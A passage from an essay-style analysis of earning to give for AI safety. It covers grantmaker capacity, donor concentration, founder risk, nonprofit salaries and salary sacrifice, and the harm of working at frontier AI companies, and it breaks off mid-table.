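The argument is more useful to people with savings than to people choosing a career. An engineer who has saved $200,000 can give it this month, but a graduate starting a well-paid career will make most of her donations years from now, when much of the new money may already have arrived.

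### The shortage of grantmakers

Deciding where new donations go takes grantmakers, and there are an estimated 30 to 60 in AI safety worldwide. If they had handled all of the roughly $540 million from the six large funders in 2025, each would have been responsible for $9 million to $18 million on average. Another $590 million a year would more than double that.

A grantmaker checks each applicant's past work and budget and asks other experts whether the plan makes sense. In AI safety, grantmakers also have to judge whether the research might speed up dangerous AI. Much of this depends on knowing the people in a small field, so a funder can't quickly hire outsiders to do it. When Coefficient Giving greatly expanded its technical safety grants in 2025, the team making them roughly tripled in size.

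The new donors have demanding jobs and little time to investigate charities. Shorb expects anyone who can find their contact details to "be knocking down their door". The donors can save time by turning to advisers such as Coefficient Giving or Longview Philanthropy, but the advisers still need grantmakers. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

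Suppose donors make an extra $600 million available for AI safety every year, and grantmakers can handle an extra $200 million in the first year, $400 million in the second and $600 million in the third.

| Year | Extra money available | Extra money spent | Left unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600m | $200m | $400m |
| 2 | $1,000m | $400m | $600m |
| 3 | $1,200m | $600m | $600m |

At the end of the third year, $600 million has still not been granted, even though grantmakers can handle each year's new donations by then. Funders could shorten the delay by making larger grants to groups they already know, which takes less checking per dollar. That works only if those groups can hire enough people to use the money.

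The shortage makes grantmaking valuable direct work. If a grantmaker directs $10 million a year and chooses projects 10% better than the next-best candidate for the job would have, the improvement is worth $1 million a year. Even if new money halves what each dollar achieves, the improvement would do as much good as $500,000 donated today, which is more than most people could give. The gain could be larger if the money would otherwise sit unspent. But a poor judge could easily choose projects 10% worse than the other candidate would have.

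Small donors who already know a good project can fund it without waiting for a grantmaker, but donations to a fund may be delayed because the same few grantmakers handle everyone's money.

### Saving to give later when AI may arrive soon

A donor can also invest money and give away a larger sum later. Whether this makes sense depends partly on the donor's AI timelines, meaning how soon they expect AI systems to be able to do most of what people can. If timelines are short, the chance to reduce the risk may pass before the donor gives anything.

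Let *r* be the yearly return on the savings, and *h* the chance each year that donations lose their power to affect the risk. A dollar saved for *n* years is then worth, compared with a dollar given now:

value = ((1 + *r*) × (1 − *h*))ⁿ

At a 7% return and a 10% yearly chance, a dollar saved for ten years is worth about 69 cents. If the yearly chance is 2%, it is worth $1.61, and saving looks better than giving now. The two options are equal when the yearly chance is about 6.5%. If other donors' money also halves what a later dollar achieves, the $1.61 falls to about 80 cents, so giving now is better even for a donor with fairly long timelines.

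Employees with AI company shares have had a much better reason to wait. Anthropic shares sold for $25.91 in the tender offer and were worth about $73 in late November, so someone who kept theirs had 2.8 times as much to give after seven months. Giving earlier rarely has an advantage that large. But the rise also made other shareholders richer, which lowers the value of each donated dollar if many of them fund the same work. Shareholders also can't count on another such rise. The price reached $115 on the first day of trading and had fallen by more than a third by 27 November.

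AI shares are also likely to be worth most when AI is advancing quickly, which could leave little time to spend the money. An employee worried about this could donate some shares as each lock-up ends instead of holding them all for a higher price.

The best argument for saving is that money may become more useful later. Donors will know more about which projects work, and they may be able to pay for AI systems that do safety research, which would ease the shortage of skilled people. A donor who expects this could keep part of their money in reserve, but would need to find someone who could spend it well at short notice.

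## How few donors supply most of the money

Most people who donate to AI safety own no shares in an AI company, and the typical donor gives little. The most detailed figures come from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, in which about 1,400 members of the effective altruism movement reported how much they donated to all causes in 2019. The median was $528 and the average was $7,516.

The average is so much higher because 1.3% of donors, fewer than 20 people, gave 60% of the money. Without them, the average would have been about $3,000. The year before, 1.3% of donors gave 57% of a total of $16.1 million, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*.

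### What salaried donors give

Income explains part of the gap. The six people in the 2020 survey who earned at least $1 million gave 35% of the total, or more than $600,000 each on average. The eight who earned between $500,000 and $1 million gave about $80,000 each. The 395 people earning $50,000 to $100,000 gave the second-largest total of any income group, because there were so many of them.

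There are so few large donors that one or two can change a country's result. People in the UK were 11% of the sample and gave 41% of the money, but their lead disappears if Rethink Priorities counts at most $100,000 per donor. Almost a third of respondents skipped the donation question, so the average depends heavily on which rich people answered it.

People in for-profit jobs who said they were earning to give made up about 15% of the sample and gave nearly half of the money. The median person who reported earning to give donated about $2,000, or 4.6% of their income, and only about 30% gave at least a tenth. Most of them did not meet 80,000 Hours' definition of earning to give, which requires donating a large part of the extra earnings.

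The 2024 survey of effective altruism leaders implied that someone would have to donate about $29,600 a year to do as much good as they would in a junior direct job, even if a runner-up would otherwise fill it. Most people who say they are earning to give would therefore do more good in such a job, if they could get one. Some will give much more later, since donations in the survey rose with age and income.

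Staff of nonprofits connected with effective altruism made up 8% of the sample but gave 12% of the money. Some people who choose direct work therefore still donate, though nobody knows how much these employees would have given from a better-paid job.

Recorded donations are similarly concentrated at Giving What We Can (GWWC), a nonprofit whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)* reports that less than 1% of GWWC's donors, a few dozen people, gave half of the recorded donations. Hundreds of others gave the next 40%. An outside evaluation, CEARCH's *GWWC's Giving Multiplier*, also found the money "very top heavy".

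*Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) estimates that the average person who takes the 10% pledge donates about $100,000 between signing it and retiring. The ten largest active pledgers each gave between $445,000 and $7 million in 2023. The largest gave about as much that year as 70 average pledgers are estimated to give before retiring.

Well-paid employees are still important donors in these records. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, from Giving What We Can, reports that people giving between $10,000 and $100,000 supply more money than any other group. A senior engineer can afford to give that much without owning a company.

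### How a power law works

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large values make up most of the total. A power law is a simple example. Under a power law, the number of people who give at least *x* dollars is:

number of donors = *C* ÷ *x*ᵃ

*C* depends on the size of the group, and *a* determines how quickly large gifts become rare. If a gift ten times as large is five times as rare, *a* is about 0.7. The table shows 781 imaginary donors who roughly follow this pattern.

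| Gift per donor | Number of donors | Total | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 625 | $625,000 | 3% |
| $10,000 | 125 | $1.25m | 6% |
| $100,000 | 25 | $2.5m | 13% |
| $1m | 5 | $5m | 26% |
| $10m | 1 | $10m | 52% |

The median gift is $1,000, but the average is about $24,800. Without the largest donor, the average falls to about $12,000 and the median stays the same.

Large donors supply most of the money here because, from each gift size to the next, the amount given rises faster than the number of donors falls. If a gift ten times as large were 20 times as rare, the people giving $1,000 would supply most of the money. Real donations don't follow the formula exactly, but both sets of records are much closer to the table than to a pattern in which most donors give close to the average.

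### Founders and early employees

Most new companies leave their founders with little, but a few make them extremely rich. Founders Pledge is a nonprofit whose members promise to donate part of what they receive when they sell their companies. According to Founders Pledge's *Support our mission*, more than 2,300 members have pledged over $13.6 billion. Charities and other causes have received $1.9 billion so far, about 14% of that sum.

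That averages about $5.9 million pledged and $830,000 given per member. The amount given is already eight times what an average Giving What We Can pledger donates in a lifetime. A few large sales could account for most of it, though, so the typical founder may have given much less. Much of the pledged sum is the estimated value of shares that members haven't sold, and some of their companies will fail.

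Only part of this money goes to charities that Founders Pledge considers especially effective. Founders Pledge says that by March 2026, its members and the wider public had given $493 million to charities it recommends. Those charities' work includes health, education and climate change as well as catastrophic risks, so AI safety can have received only a fraction of the total.

Early employees take a smaller version of the founder's gamble. If a company sells for $1 billion, a founder who owns 20% receives $200 million before tax, while an early engineer with 0.2% receives $2 million. The engineer also earns a salary and can donate from it even if the shares become worthless. At the rare company that becomes enormous, a small stake is enough to make someone a major donor, as has happened at Anthropic.

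### AI safety's largest individual donors

AI safety depends on even fewer donors than effective altruism as a whole. Through Good Ventures, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, probably supply more than half of the philanthropic funding for AI safety.

Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype, finances most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and also supports Founders Pledge.

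In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu coins worth about $665 million. This may be the largest single gift to an organisation in the field, and it is more than the field's six largest funders gave in all of 2025. Shiba Inu is a joke cryptocurrency, and its creators had sent Buterin a huge quantity without being asked.

Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the cryptocurrency companies Ripple and Stellar, put about $1 billion into the Navigation Fund. Its grants, which cover several causes, grew from $4 million in its first year to over $60 million by 2025.

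These fortunes are poor evidence that earning to give works as a career plan. Facebook and Skype were founded before the term "earning to give" existed, and Buterin could hardly have planned to receive the coins. Sam Bankman-Fried, the best-known donor to reach this scale after setting out to earn to give, was convicted of fraud.

If most large donors become rich first and choose a cause later, persuading rich people to give may raise more money than trying to become one of them. It isn't clear how easy they are to persuade. Two pledgers who gave over $1 million a year on average told Whitfield that Giving What We Can had no effect on their giving. But in the 2025 evaluation, Giving What We Can reports that several people now giving at that level say the organization affects how much they give.

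### The case for taking bigger risks

A field that receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year can use a donor's second million dollars about as well as the first, so an even chance of giving $2 million is worth about as much as a certain gift of $1 million. People do have good reason to avoid risks with money they will spend on themselves, though, because a second million improves a life much less than the first.

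On this argument, people who earn to give should choose the career with the highest expected donation (the average of all possible amounts, weighted by how likely each one is), even if they will most likely end up giving nothing.

The software engineer from the earlier example could donate an extra $300,000 a year from her commercial job, or $3 million over ten years. Suppose she could found a company instead. The chances of success below are invented.

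| Result after ten years | Chance | Her gift | Contribution to the expected gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company fails | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| She sells it for a modest sum | 9% | $5m | $450,000 |
| She sells it for a large sum | 0.9% | $100m | $900,000 |
| It becomes one of the world's biggest companies | 0.1% | $5bn | $5m |

Her expected gift is $6.35 million, more than twice what she would give from the job, although nine founders in ten give nothing.

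Most of that figure comes from the last row. If the chance of enormous success is one in 3,000 instead of one in 1,000, her expected gift falls to about $3 million, and founding a company is no better than keeping the job. She has no way to measure a chance that small. Founders also tend to be optimistic, and Christiano thought people overestimated even their ordinary future earnings.

The risk remains large even for a movement of founders. If 1,000 people took this gamble independently, there would be a 37% chance that none of them reached the last row. In that case, they would give about $1.35 billion in total, less than half of the $3 billion that 1,000 salaried engineers would have given.

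Some people also argue that risky careers raise total donations because the people who succeed give away a larger share of their income. Ten engineers who each earn $150,000 a year and give 10% donate $150,000 in total. If they all founded companies instead, nine might earn $60,000 and the tenth $960,000, which would leave their combined income unchanged. If the nine still gave 10% and the tenth gave half, the group would donate $534,000.

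But the ten engineers could donate the same total by each giving about 36% of their salary, and each would keep $96,600 for certain. They would probably prefer that to a 90% chance of keeping $54,000 and a 10% chance of keeping $480,000. The gamble raises more money only if they would refuse to give 36% of an ordinary salary. There is also only fairly weak evidence that winners are more generous. In the 2020 survey, Rethink Priorities found that donations rose roughly in proportion to income, with some sign that the highest earners gave a larger share.

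### Why the gamble is worth less than it looks

A gift of $5 billion is large enough to have diminishing returns. Suppose the field receives $540 million a year from other donors and that each doubling of its budget does the same amount of good, as in the earlier calculation for Kaufman's gift. If the engineer spreads her $5 billion over ten years, each dollar does about 71% as much good as a small donor's dollar. The expected value of founding a company is then about $4.9 million, still well above that of the job. If she gives everything in one year, it drops to about $2.5 million, which is less than that of the job.

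Her success may also come when other donors are rich. Technology shares often rise and fall together, and so do cryptocurrencies, and in 2022 AI safety's funders lost money on both. Let *G* be the engineer's gift and *q* what a marginal dollar achieves at the time she gives it. Then:

expected good = E(*G*) × E(*q*) + cov(*G*, *q*)

E means the expected value. The covariance, cov, is negative if she tends to give more when a dollar does less good. Suppose booms and slumps are equally likely, and a dollar does half as much good as usual in a boom and one and a half times as much in a slump. If her company can succeed only in a boom, her expected $6.35 million does as much good as about $3.2 million would in normal times. The salaried job lets her give in both, so its $3 million does as much good as it would in normal times, and the two careers do nearly equal good.

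This argument counts most strongly against founding an AI company to fund AI safety. Such a company would probably do best in the same boom that enriched Anthropic's shareholders. A founder who sells medical equipment or farm machinery is more likely to have money when other donors don't.

Founders often work very long hours for low pay, and the engineer would give up a job that lets her donate $300,000 a year and still live well. After ten years she would most likely have donated nothing and saved little. But she would have learned to hire and manage people, which AI safety groups need, and could move to direct work without giving up any donations. She could also gain that experience by founding a safety nonprofit instead.

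The worst result in the table is a donation of zero, but a company can also do serious harm, as FTX did to its customers. A founder who cares only about the expected donation may take risks with other people's money that they would never have accepted.

Lists of major donors suffer from survivorship bias because they include only people whose companies succeeded. Someone who founded a company in order to donate, ran out of money after three years and went back to programming doesn't appear on them. Founders Pledge's averages have the same problem, because people generally join once they own shares worth pledging. To estimate her chances, the engineer would need to know what happened to everyone who started a company with similar skills and plans, including those who gave up early.

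### Do salaried donors still matter?

Someone who gives $100,000 a year gives more than 99% of the people who answered the donation question in the 2020 survey. Coefficient Giving gave about 4,000 times that amount to AI safety in 2025.

Salaried donors together supply little of the field's money. In the 2020 survey, the people who said where their money went reported giving only $418,403 to charities working on AI or the long-term future. Giving What We Can's donors and pledgers now record over $80 million a year in donations, but only slightly more than 10% of the money in its 2020–2022 records went to "creating a better future", the category that includes AI safety. If the share is still about the same, the whole category receives roughly $8 million a year, which is 1.5% of what the six large AI safety funders gave in 2025.

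An individual gift can still be valuable. If $100,000 pays for a researcher whom nobody else would fund, the researcher does the same work whether the rest of the field spends $10 million or $1 billion. Large donors reduce the value of the gift only by funding the best projects first, and they leave some good ones, such as lobbying groups, to others. The engineer should therefore compare what her donations would achieve with what she would achieve in a direct job, and Moskovitz's fortune matters only as far as it affects that comparison.

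Salaried donors can also get some of the advantages of scale without founding a company. In a donor lottery, each person pays into a shared pot, and the winner decides which charities receive the money. If 20 people each contribute $50,000, each has a 5% chance of directing $1 million, so each still directs $50,000 on average. Only the winner has to spend weeks investigating charities, and $1 million is enough to justify the effort. The lottery is less useful to a donor who already knows a small group that needs $50,000 now.

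## Pay at AI safety nonprofits and salary sacrifice

How much more someone could donate from a commercial job depends partly on what a nonprofit would pay them. Some AI safety nonprofits now pay so well that a researcher might give up little income by joining one.

### What the jobs pay

For example, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advertised a research job in March 2026 (*Member of Technical Staff, Research*) with a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional researchers. In two older advertisements, METR offered $158,000 to $276,000 and, for research engineers, $180,000 to $420,000. METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs".

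Other safety jobs pay much less. ZipRecruiter lists a 2026 job leading AI safety workshops in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at $100,000 to $150,000. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, offered operations managers about the same and research engineers somewhat more, according to advertisements on the job board Jobera that are several years old.

| Job | Pay per year | What the figure covers |
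|---|---|---|
| METR, research staff, 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 | Base salary |
| Workshop lead, 2026 | $100,000–$150,000 | Advertised pay |
| Center for AI Safety, research engineer, several years old | $140,000–$200,000 | Advertised pay |
| Center for AI Safety, operations manager, several years old | $110,000–$150,000 | Advertised pay |
| Research engineers at many AI employers, 2026 | $229,000–$392,000 | Average base range in 104 advertisements |
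| OpenAI, median, 2026 | $795,000 | Total pay, including shares |

The last two rows come from The AI Market Pulse and AI Tech Connect, small websites that track salaries, so they are only a rough guide. AI Tech Connect puts base salaries at OpenAI at about $350,000 to $400,000, which is within METR's range, so most of the difference in total pay is in shares, which many OpenAI employees can't yet sell.

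A few researchers could earn far more. In 2024, The Information reported that Meta's top AI researchers earned around $1 million to $2 million a year, and that OpenAI recruiters had mentioned packages of $5 million to $10 million to some researchers at Google.

Government jobs usually pay less than METR does. In 2025 the main US federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200, even for senior staff in expensive cities. Someone who chooses government policy work may therefore give up more pay than someone who chooses research at a nonprofit.

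### What the pay gap does to the comparison

In the formula for comparing the two paths, *G* is the extra money a person would donate each year if they took the commercial job. Suppose they would give away the same share of their pay, *s*, on either path. Then:

*G* = *s* × (commercial pay − nonprofit pay)

Suppose a researcher would earn $350,000 at METR and gives away half her income. If she could otherwise earn the same salary in an ordinary research engineering job, *G* is zero and she has no reason to earn to give. *G* rises to about $222,500 a year if her alternative is a job at OpenAI at the median of $795,000. That is more than the $151,800 a year by which leaders in the 2024 survey valued a senior first-choice hire over the runner-up, although most of those leaders worked outside AI safety. *G* also leaves out any harm the OpenAI job might do.

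Jeff Kaufman's accounts show how a real pay gap affected donations. *Money* lists his pay as $634,000 at Google in 2021 and his salary as $145,000 in 2023 at SecureBio, the nonprofit that runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory. *Donations* reports that he and his wife had a combined income of $782,000 in 2021 and donated $400,000. In 2023 they had an income of $153,800 and donated $74,000. Their income fell by about $628,000 and their donations by $326,000, slightly more than half as much. The usual gap was probably smaller, since 2021 was their best year and they gave about $265,000 in 2020.

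Higher nonprofit pay can also change which path is better. The software engineer in the earlier example would donate $310,000 a year from a commercial job and $10,000 from a nonprofit salary of $150,000. If the nonprofit instead paid $350,000 and she donated $110,000 of it, *G* would fall from $300,000 to $200,000. That is below her break-even donation of $270,000, so she should take the nonprofit job. This assumes that the nonprofit would have paid the runner-up $350,000 too, so that hiring her costs it nothing extra.

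The same reasoning applies to the pay that direct workers give up. An engineer who leaves a $400,000 job for a $200,000 one gives up $200,000 a year before tax, but the nonprofit doesn't necessarily gain that amount. If the runner-up would also have worked for $200,000, the nonprofit saves nothing by hiring her. It gains from her sacrifice only if an equally good replacement would have cost more.

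The experienced people whom nonprofits most want to hire often give up the most pay, because nonprofit salaries can rise slowly with experience. In the 2024 survey, leaders' median valuations of senior hires were four to five times those of junior hires, and Rethink Priorities suspected that pay differs by less. The top of METR's pay range is 1.8 times the bottom. At Google, Kaufman's pay rose more than fivefold between 2012 and 2021, partly because of promotions and partly because the share price rose. At SecureBio, he earned $145,000 in both 2023 and 2024, although he became a co-leader of his project in 2024.

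### How salary sacrifice works

Salary sacrifice means accepting less pay than the employer is willing to pay, so that the employer keeps the difference. In Britain the term more often refers to a formal arrangement to exchange pay for benefits such as pension contributions.

In a salary sacrifice, the nonprofit first decides what it would pay, and the employee then asks for a lower salary before earning the money. The nonprofit runs its payroll on the lower figure and keeps the difference, and neither of them pays tax on that difference. The employee can later ask to return to full pay. Giving What We Can counts the forgone pay towards its 10% pledge if the cut is voluntary and easy to reverse.

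The main advantage of salary sacrifice over donating is lower tax. Kaufman (2022), in *Passing Up Pay*, considers a Massachusetts couple whose employers would pay them a combined $300,000 a year, and compares two ways they could keep $99,000 a year for themselves. The table uses his figures, and its last row totals what each option leaves for charity.

| | Full pay, half donated | Lower pay |
|---|---|---|
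| Pay | $300,000 | $130,000 |
| Donations | $150,000 | $0 |
| Taxes the couple pay | $51,000 | $31,000 |
| Left for the couple | $99,000 | $99,000 |
| Taxes their employers pay | $22,000 | $9,000 |
| Money for charity | $150,000 | $183,000 |

The lower salary leaves an extra $33,000 for charity, equal to a third of what the couple keep, because donations from a higher salary would reduce only their federal income tax. They and their employers would still owe Social Security and Medicare taxes on the donated money, and the couple would owe state income tax on it.

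Tax changes that took effect in 2026 slightly increase the advantage. People who itemise their deductions can now deduct only the part of their gifts above 0.5% of their income, so for a couple with $300,000, the first $1,500 of donations no longer reduces their tax (Frerichs, 2025, *Your Top Earning Donors Need to Donate Before 2026*). People who don't itemise can now deduct up to $1,000, or $2,000 for a couple (Gose, 2025, *What the New Tax Law Might Mean for Giving*).

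The disadvantage of salary sacrifice is that the employee can't choose who gets the money. In Kaufman's example, a donation to another charity would need to do 183 ÷ 150 = 1.22 times as much good per dollar to be worth the extra tax. A commenter on *Consider Earning Less* (ElliotJDavies, 2023) estimated that Americans who take full pay and donate usually lose 20% to 42% of the money to tax. By the formula used earlier for lobbying gifts, the other charity would then have to do 1.25 times as much good per dollar at a 20% loss and about 1.72 times as much at a 42% loss, which applies when the donor gets no federal deduction.

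Forgone pay, like a donation, may also lead a foundation to cut its grant and spend the money on other projects. Kaufman accepted this because he generally liked those funders' other grants. One of his readers had stopped giving up pay at a well-funded organisation because of this effect, and started supporting individuals whom the large funders might miss.

For someone at a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, that reader's approach looks better. Todd guessed that groups cut off from Good Ventures' money faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as they otherwise would. If he was right, a deductible gift to one of them would do more good than forgone pay, even after losing 20% to tax. Gifts to lobbying groups and candidates aren't deductible, so they would have to do about 1.7 times as much good per dollar to match forgone pay, which is near the lower end of Todd's range.

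An employer could try to provide both benefits by sending part of an employee's pay straight to a charity the employee picks, but Kaufman suspected that the tax authorities would treat the donated pay as income if employees could decide how much to redirect. Employers can more easily match donations or give every employee the same sum to direct to charity.

### Kaufman's forgone pay

Kaufman (2025) explains in *Voluntary Salary Reduction* that he thought he and his wife had been drawing on their savings to donate. When he checked, they were $9,000 richer after inflation than when he left Google two years earlier, despite giving away half their income. He asked SecureBio to cut his $145,000 salary by $15,000, starting in January 2025.

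In August he raised the cut to $135,000 a year. His salary had gone up, and his wife's employer had stopped allowing voluntary reductions, so the couple took their pay cut through SecureBio instead. His public list of donations shows $61,000 of forgone pay for 2025 and $22,500 for January and February 2026.

He then went back to full pay because he wanted more choice over where the money went. By then SecureBio was raising money more easily, and as a charity it could draw on funds that couldn't go to some of the other work he wanted to support. In March 2026 he and his wife gave $8,200 to two political candidates, which SecureBio could not legally have done with the salary he had given up.

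Kaufman doesn't count forgone pay towards his target of giving half. In 2025 he and his wife donated $142,484, or 81% of their income, partly from savings. Counting the $61,000 in salary he gave up that year as both income and a donation would raise that to about 86%. He also doesn't count the pay cut he took when he left Google, which was about eight times his forgone salary in 2025.

One of Kaufman's readers thought Kaufman should count his forgone salary, because the amount is clear in his case. Someone who left industry years ago can only guess what they would earn there now. The reader also estimated that half of the people he had heard of leaving earning-to-give jobs would have struggled to be happy if they had stayed.

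### Effects on budgets and colleagues

An employee who gives up pay has little proof of it, whereas a donor gets a tax receipt. Kaufman worried that a mortgage lender would look only at the lower salary, and that journalists might accuse him of not giving what he claimed. Some readers feared that a low salary would also weaken a person's position when negotiating for a later job. Kaufman doubted this for people with industry experience, who can use competing offers to negotiate.

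Forgone pay can also make a nonprofit look cheaper to run than it is. Suppose a group needs $1 million a year at full salaries, and one employee gives up $135,000. The group spends only $865,000, but if that employee leaves, it may need the full $1 million. Giving What We Can, where several staff have taken voluntary pay cuts, avoids this by budgeting for full salaries. When it estimates its cost-effectiveness, it ideally counts the full salary as a cost and the forgone part as income.

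The saving may also not be real. A nonprofit might agree that an employee is worth $150,000 while paying her $100,000, then refuse to pay the full amount when she asks for it. Kaufman thought this was more likely the more pay a person gives up, because money that nobody has to spend "feels less like real money". Raises also become confusing, because an employee who takes only three quarters of her salary could either ask for a higher salary or take more of her current one.

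An employee's pay cut may leave colleagues worse off when an organisation runs short of money. One of ElliotJDavies's readers compared a pay cut to a grant that the organisation can spend only on employing that person. If that person costs half as much as a slightly more productive colleague, the organisation may lay off the colleague. But lower pay can also reduce the number of people it has to lay off.

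Kaufman's strongest objection to making this a norm was social pressure. Funders might treat voluntary cuts as a sign that staff believe in their organisation, and managers might then push people to accept less. He thought it was much easier to pressure people into lower pay than into donating, and was especially worried about junior employees without savings. Someone considering a move from a $400,000 job to a $200,000 one might also decide not to move if they felt obliged to give up still more.

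### How much should a safety nonprofit pay?

The best evidence on low pay comes from outside AI safety. AIM, formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, helps people found charities, mainly to reduce poverty and animal suffering. Until 2026 it paid nearly all its staff between about £42,000 and £55,000. At least three times in 18 months, it lost its preferred candidate over a difference of about £5,000 a year.

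For a single hire, that looks like a false economy. In the 2024 survey, the average junior first-choice hire was worth $88,737 more than the runner-up, several times the £15,000 that AIM would have saved over three years. But AIM had more than 20 staff on similar salaries, and if they had all expected the same raise, it would have cost at least £300,000 over the same period.

Low pay also excluded people who couldn't afford to take the job. In AIM's April 2026 survey, 47% of staff relied on a partner, family or friends to make ends meet, and 88% were saving less than they wanted to. More than a third said they were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their pay stayed the same. AIM had hoped modest salaries would attract people who cared about the mission. It now thinks low pay also selects for people with savings, rich families or well-paid partners.

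AIM responded by letting staff in London choose their own salary between £40,000 and £90,000, based on what they need for a modest life. The average salary rose by about £10,000, and requests were well below the maximum, which people outside AIM had predicted everyone would ask for. Across 20 people, the increase costs £200,000 a year, twice as much as a £5,000 raise for everyone, but more of the money goes to people with children, debts or health problems. The result suggests that committed staff will often accept modest pay when they have a choice. However, AIM notes that these staff had already managed to live on the old salaries, and it expects future hires to ask for more.

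The case for low pay is strongest when a nonprofit has many good applicants and little money. ElliotJDavies argued in 2023 that funding had fallen since the Future Fund opened but salaries had not, leaving projects unfunded and able people without jobs. He promised to cut his own salary to the minimum wage that October.

How much a nonprofit gains from paying less depends on the other costs of employing someone. Suppose it has $4.5 million a year, and each employee takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. At salaries of $350,000 it can employ 10 people, and at $150,000 it can employ 18. The larger team gets more done if each member produces more than about 56% (10 ÷ 18) as much as a member of the smaller one. This is easy when many strong applicants will work for $150,000. It is much harder when only a few people can do the research and AI companies want them too, or when the nonprofit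 can't find enough managers for 18 people.

Donors sometimes see low pay as evidence of commitment. Someone who could earn much more elsewhere has less reason to exaggerate a charity's achievements to keep a job there. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, has kept his salary among the lowest there, partly to show staff and donors that he is serious. He later gave up his salary entirely and donated about $300,000 to keep Lightcone going. Outside AI safety, the chief executive of the Field Museum in Chicago took a $90,000 pay cut during a budget crisis. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he thought this made it somewhat easier for other staff to accept cuts.

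In both cases the person in charge took less pay, which can reassure donors without turning away junior staff who need the money. Low pay for everyone is weaker evidence of commitment, because AIM's experience suggests that who accepts it depends partly on who can afford to. Low pay may still deter people who come mainly for the money, and AIM says its nearly flat salaries keep arguments over pay to a minimum.

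METR's salaries make sense for researchers who could otherwise work at an AI company, particularly if the next-best candidate would be much worse. A nonprofit that turns away dozens of good applicants for a junior operations job would gain much less from paying that well, and could spend the difference on a second employee.

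## Earning to give in jobs that may speed up AI or do other harm

Some of the best-paid jobs for an engineer who worries about AI are at the companies that build it. An OpenAI employee on median pay could donate half of it, enough to fund two or three safety researchers, and still live well. But the employee's work may speed up the development of dangerous AI systems.

This damage is part of *H*, the harm done by the paid job. The software engineer in the earlier example estimated *H* at $20,000 a year. If she worked at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models, *H* could be close to zero or larger than the most she could donate.

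### How the work could add to the risk

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that the great majority of jobs at these companies speed up progress towards AI powerful enough to transform society. Researchers and engineers do this directly, while sales, marketing and fundraising staff bring in money for larger models. If such AI arrives sooner, researchers have less time to make it safe and governments less time to regulate it.

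80,000 Hours thinks the technical work that speeds up AI progress the most is training larger models on more data with more computing power. Adapting a finished model for customers probably speeds up progress less, although good products attract investment that pays for the next model.

Faster AI progress may not always be bad. If research slows while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, a later breakthrough could immediately run on far more hardware. AI would then improve very quickly just as it became dangerous, leaving researchers little time to study slightly weaker systems. OpenAI has made a similar argument for developing AI early, but 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, weakened that argument by trying to expand the supply of computing power.

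80,000 Hours has become more wary of these jobs. In 2023, its article *Should you work at a leading AI lab* described "many roles" as having high potential to reduce the risk. The current version, mostly from August 2024, says "some roles". When 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) introduced this version, they said events of the past year had made them more concerned. In 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, asked all staff at AI companies to reconsider their jobs. He argued on the 80,000 Hours blog that helping to make models more capable "looks worse than before", because AI systems may soon be able to take over AI research.

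### Would someone else do the work anyway?

AI companies have many applicants, so if one person turns down a job there, someone else may take it. MacAskill made this argument about morally controversial careers in general.

A criticism of MacAskill's argument published by the Uehiro Centre, an Oxford ethics institute, cites someone with more than three decades on Wall Street. He asked how much everyone in the business of packaging mortgages into securities would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had caused. His answer was "More than they have ever made." His estimate shows that large donations can be small compared with the damage, but it covers a whole industry, so it doesn't refute the claim that one person's refusal to do the work would have changed little.

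For AI companies, 80,000 Hours rejects the replaceability argument. Someone who gets an offer is probably better at the work than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, they will do more harm than that candidate would. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of skilled people, in which case an extra applicant increases the total work the companies get done.

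A researcher can't easily claim that she would be nearly irreplaceable at a safety nonprofit but that an AI company could replace her at once, because if she is much better than the next-best candidate for one job, she probably is for the other.

Another defence is that one person makes little difference in such a large industry. One of the experts 80,000 Hours consulted pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher would increase that number by a six-thousandth. The expert thought the skills and contacts a safety-minded person could gain from such work outweighed this small addition to progress. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in the argument but worries that people could use it to justify unethical actions.

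A few researchers probably contribute far more than the rest, which a headcount ignores. It is also unclear how much human researchers will matter as AI does more of the work. According to 80,000 Hours, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and found that its AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was helping to build it. One more engineer might add little, or might make an improvement that speeds up all the AI systems' later work.

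Even a tiny share of a very large harm can be serious. Suppose that dangerous AI arriving a year sooner would raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. A worker who causes one twelve-thousandth of that change raises the chance by less than one in a million, but with about 8 billion people alive, that is roughly 6,700 expected deaths.

### How large a donation could offset the harm?

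A donor could try to cancel out this added risk by funding safety work. The size of the donation needed depends on four numbers:

- *N* is the number of people whose work determines the speed of frontier AI.
- *k* is how much the donor contributes compared with the average among them.
- *r* is the share of the donor's contribution that would have happened anyway.
- *S* is the amount of donations that would lower the risk as much as losing a year raises it.

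If a year of work by all *N* people produces a year of progress, then:

*H* = *k* × (1 − *r*) × *S* ÷ *N*

Suppose the donor is an average worker in a field of 6,000, and half of her contribution would have happened without her. For *S*, suppose that losing a year does as much damage as cancelling a year of donations from the six largest AI safety funders, about $540 million in 2025. Then:

*H* = 1 × 0.5 × $540 million ÷ 6,000 = $45,000 a year

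Nobody knows the right inputs, and other plausible ones give very different answers.

| Case | *N* | *k* | *r* | *S* | Donation needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
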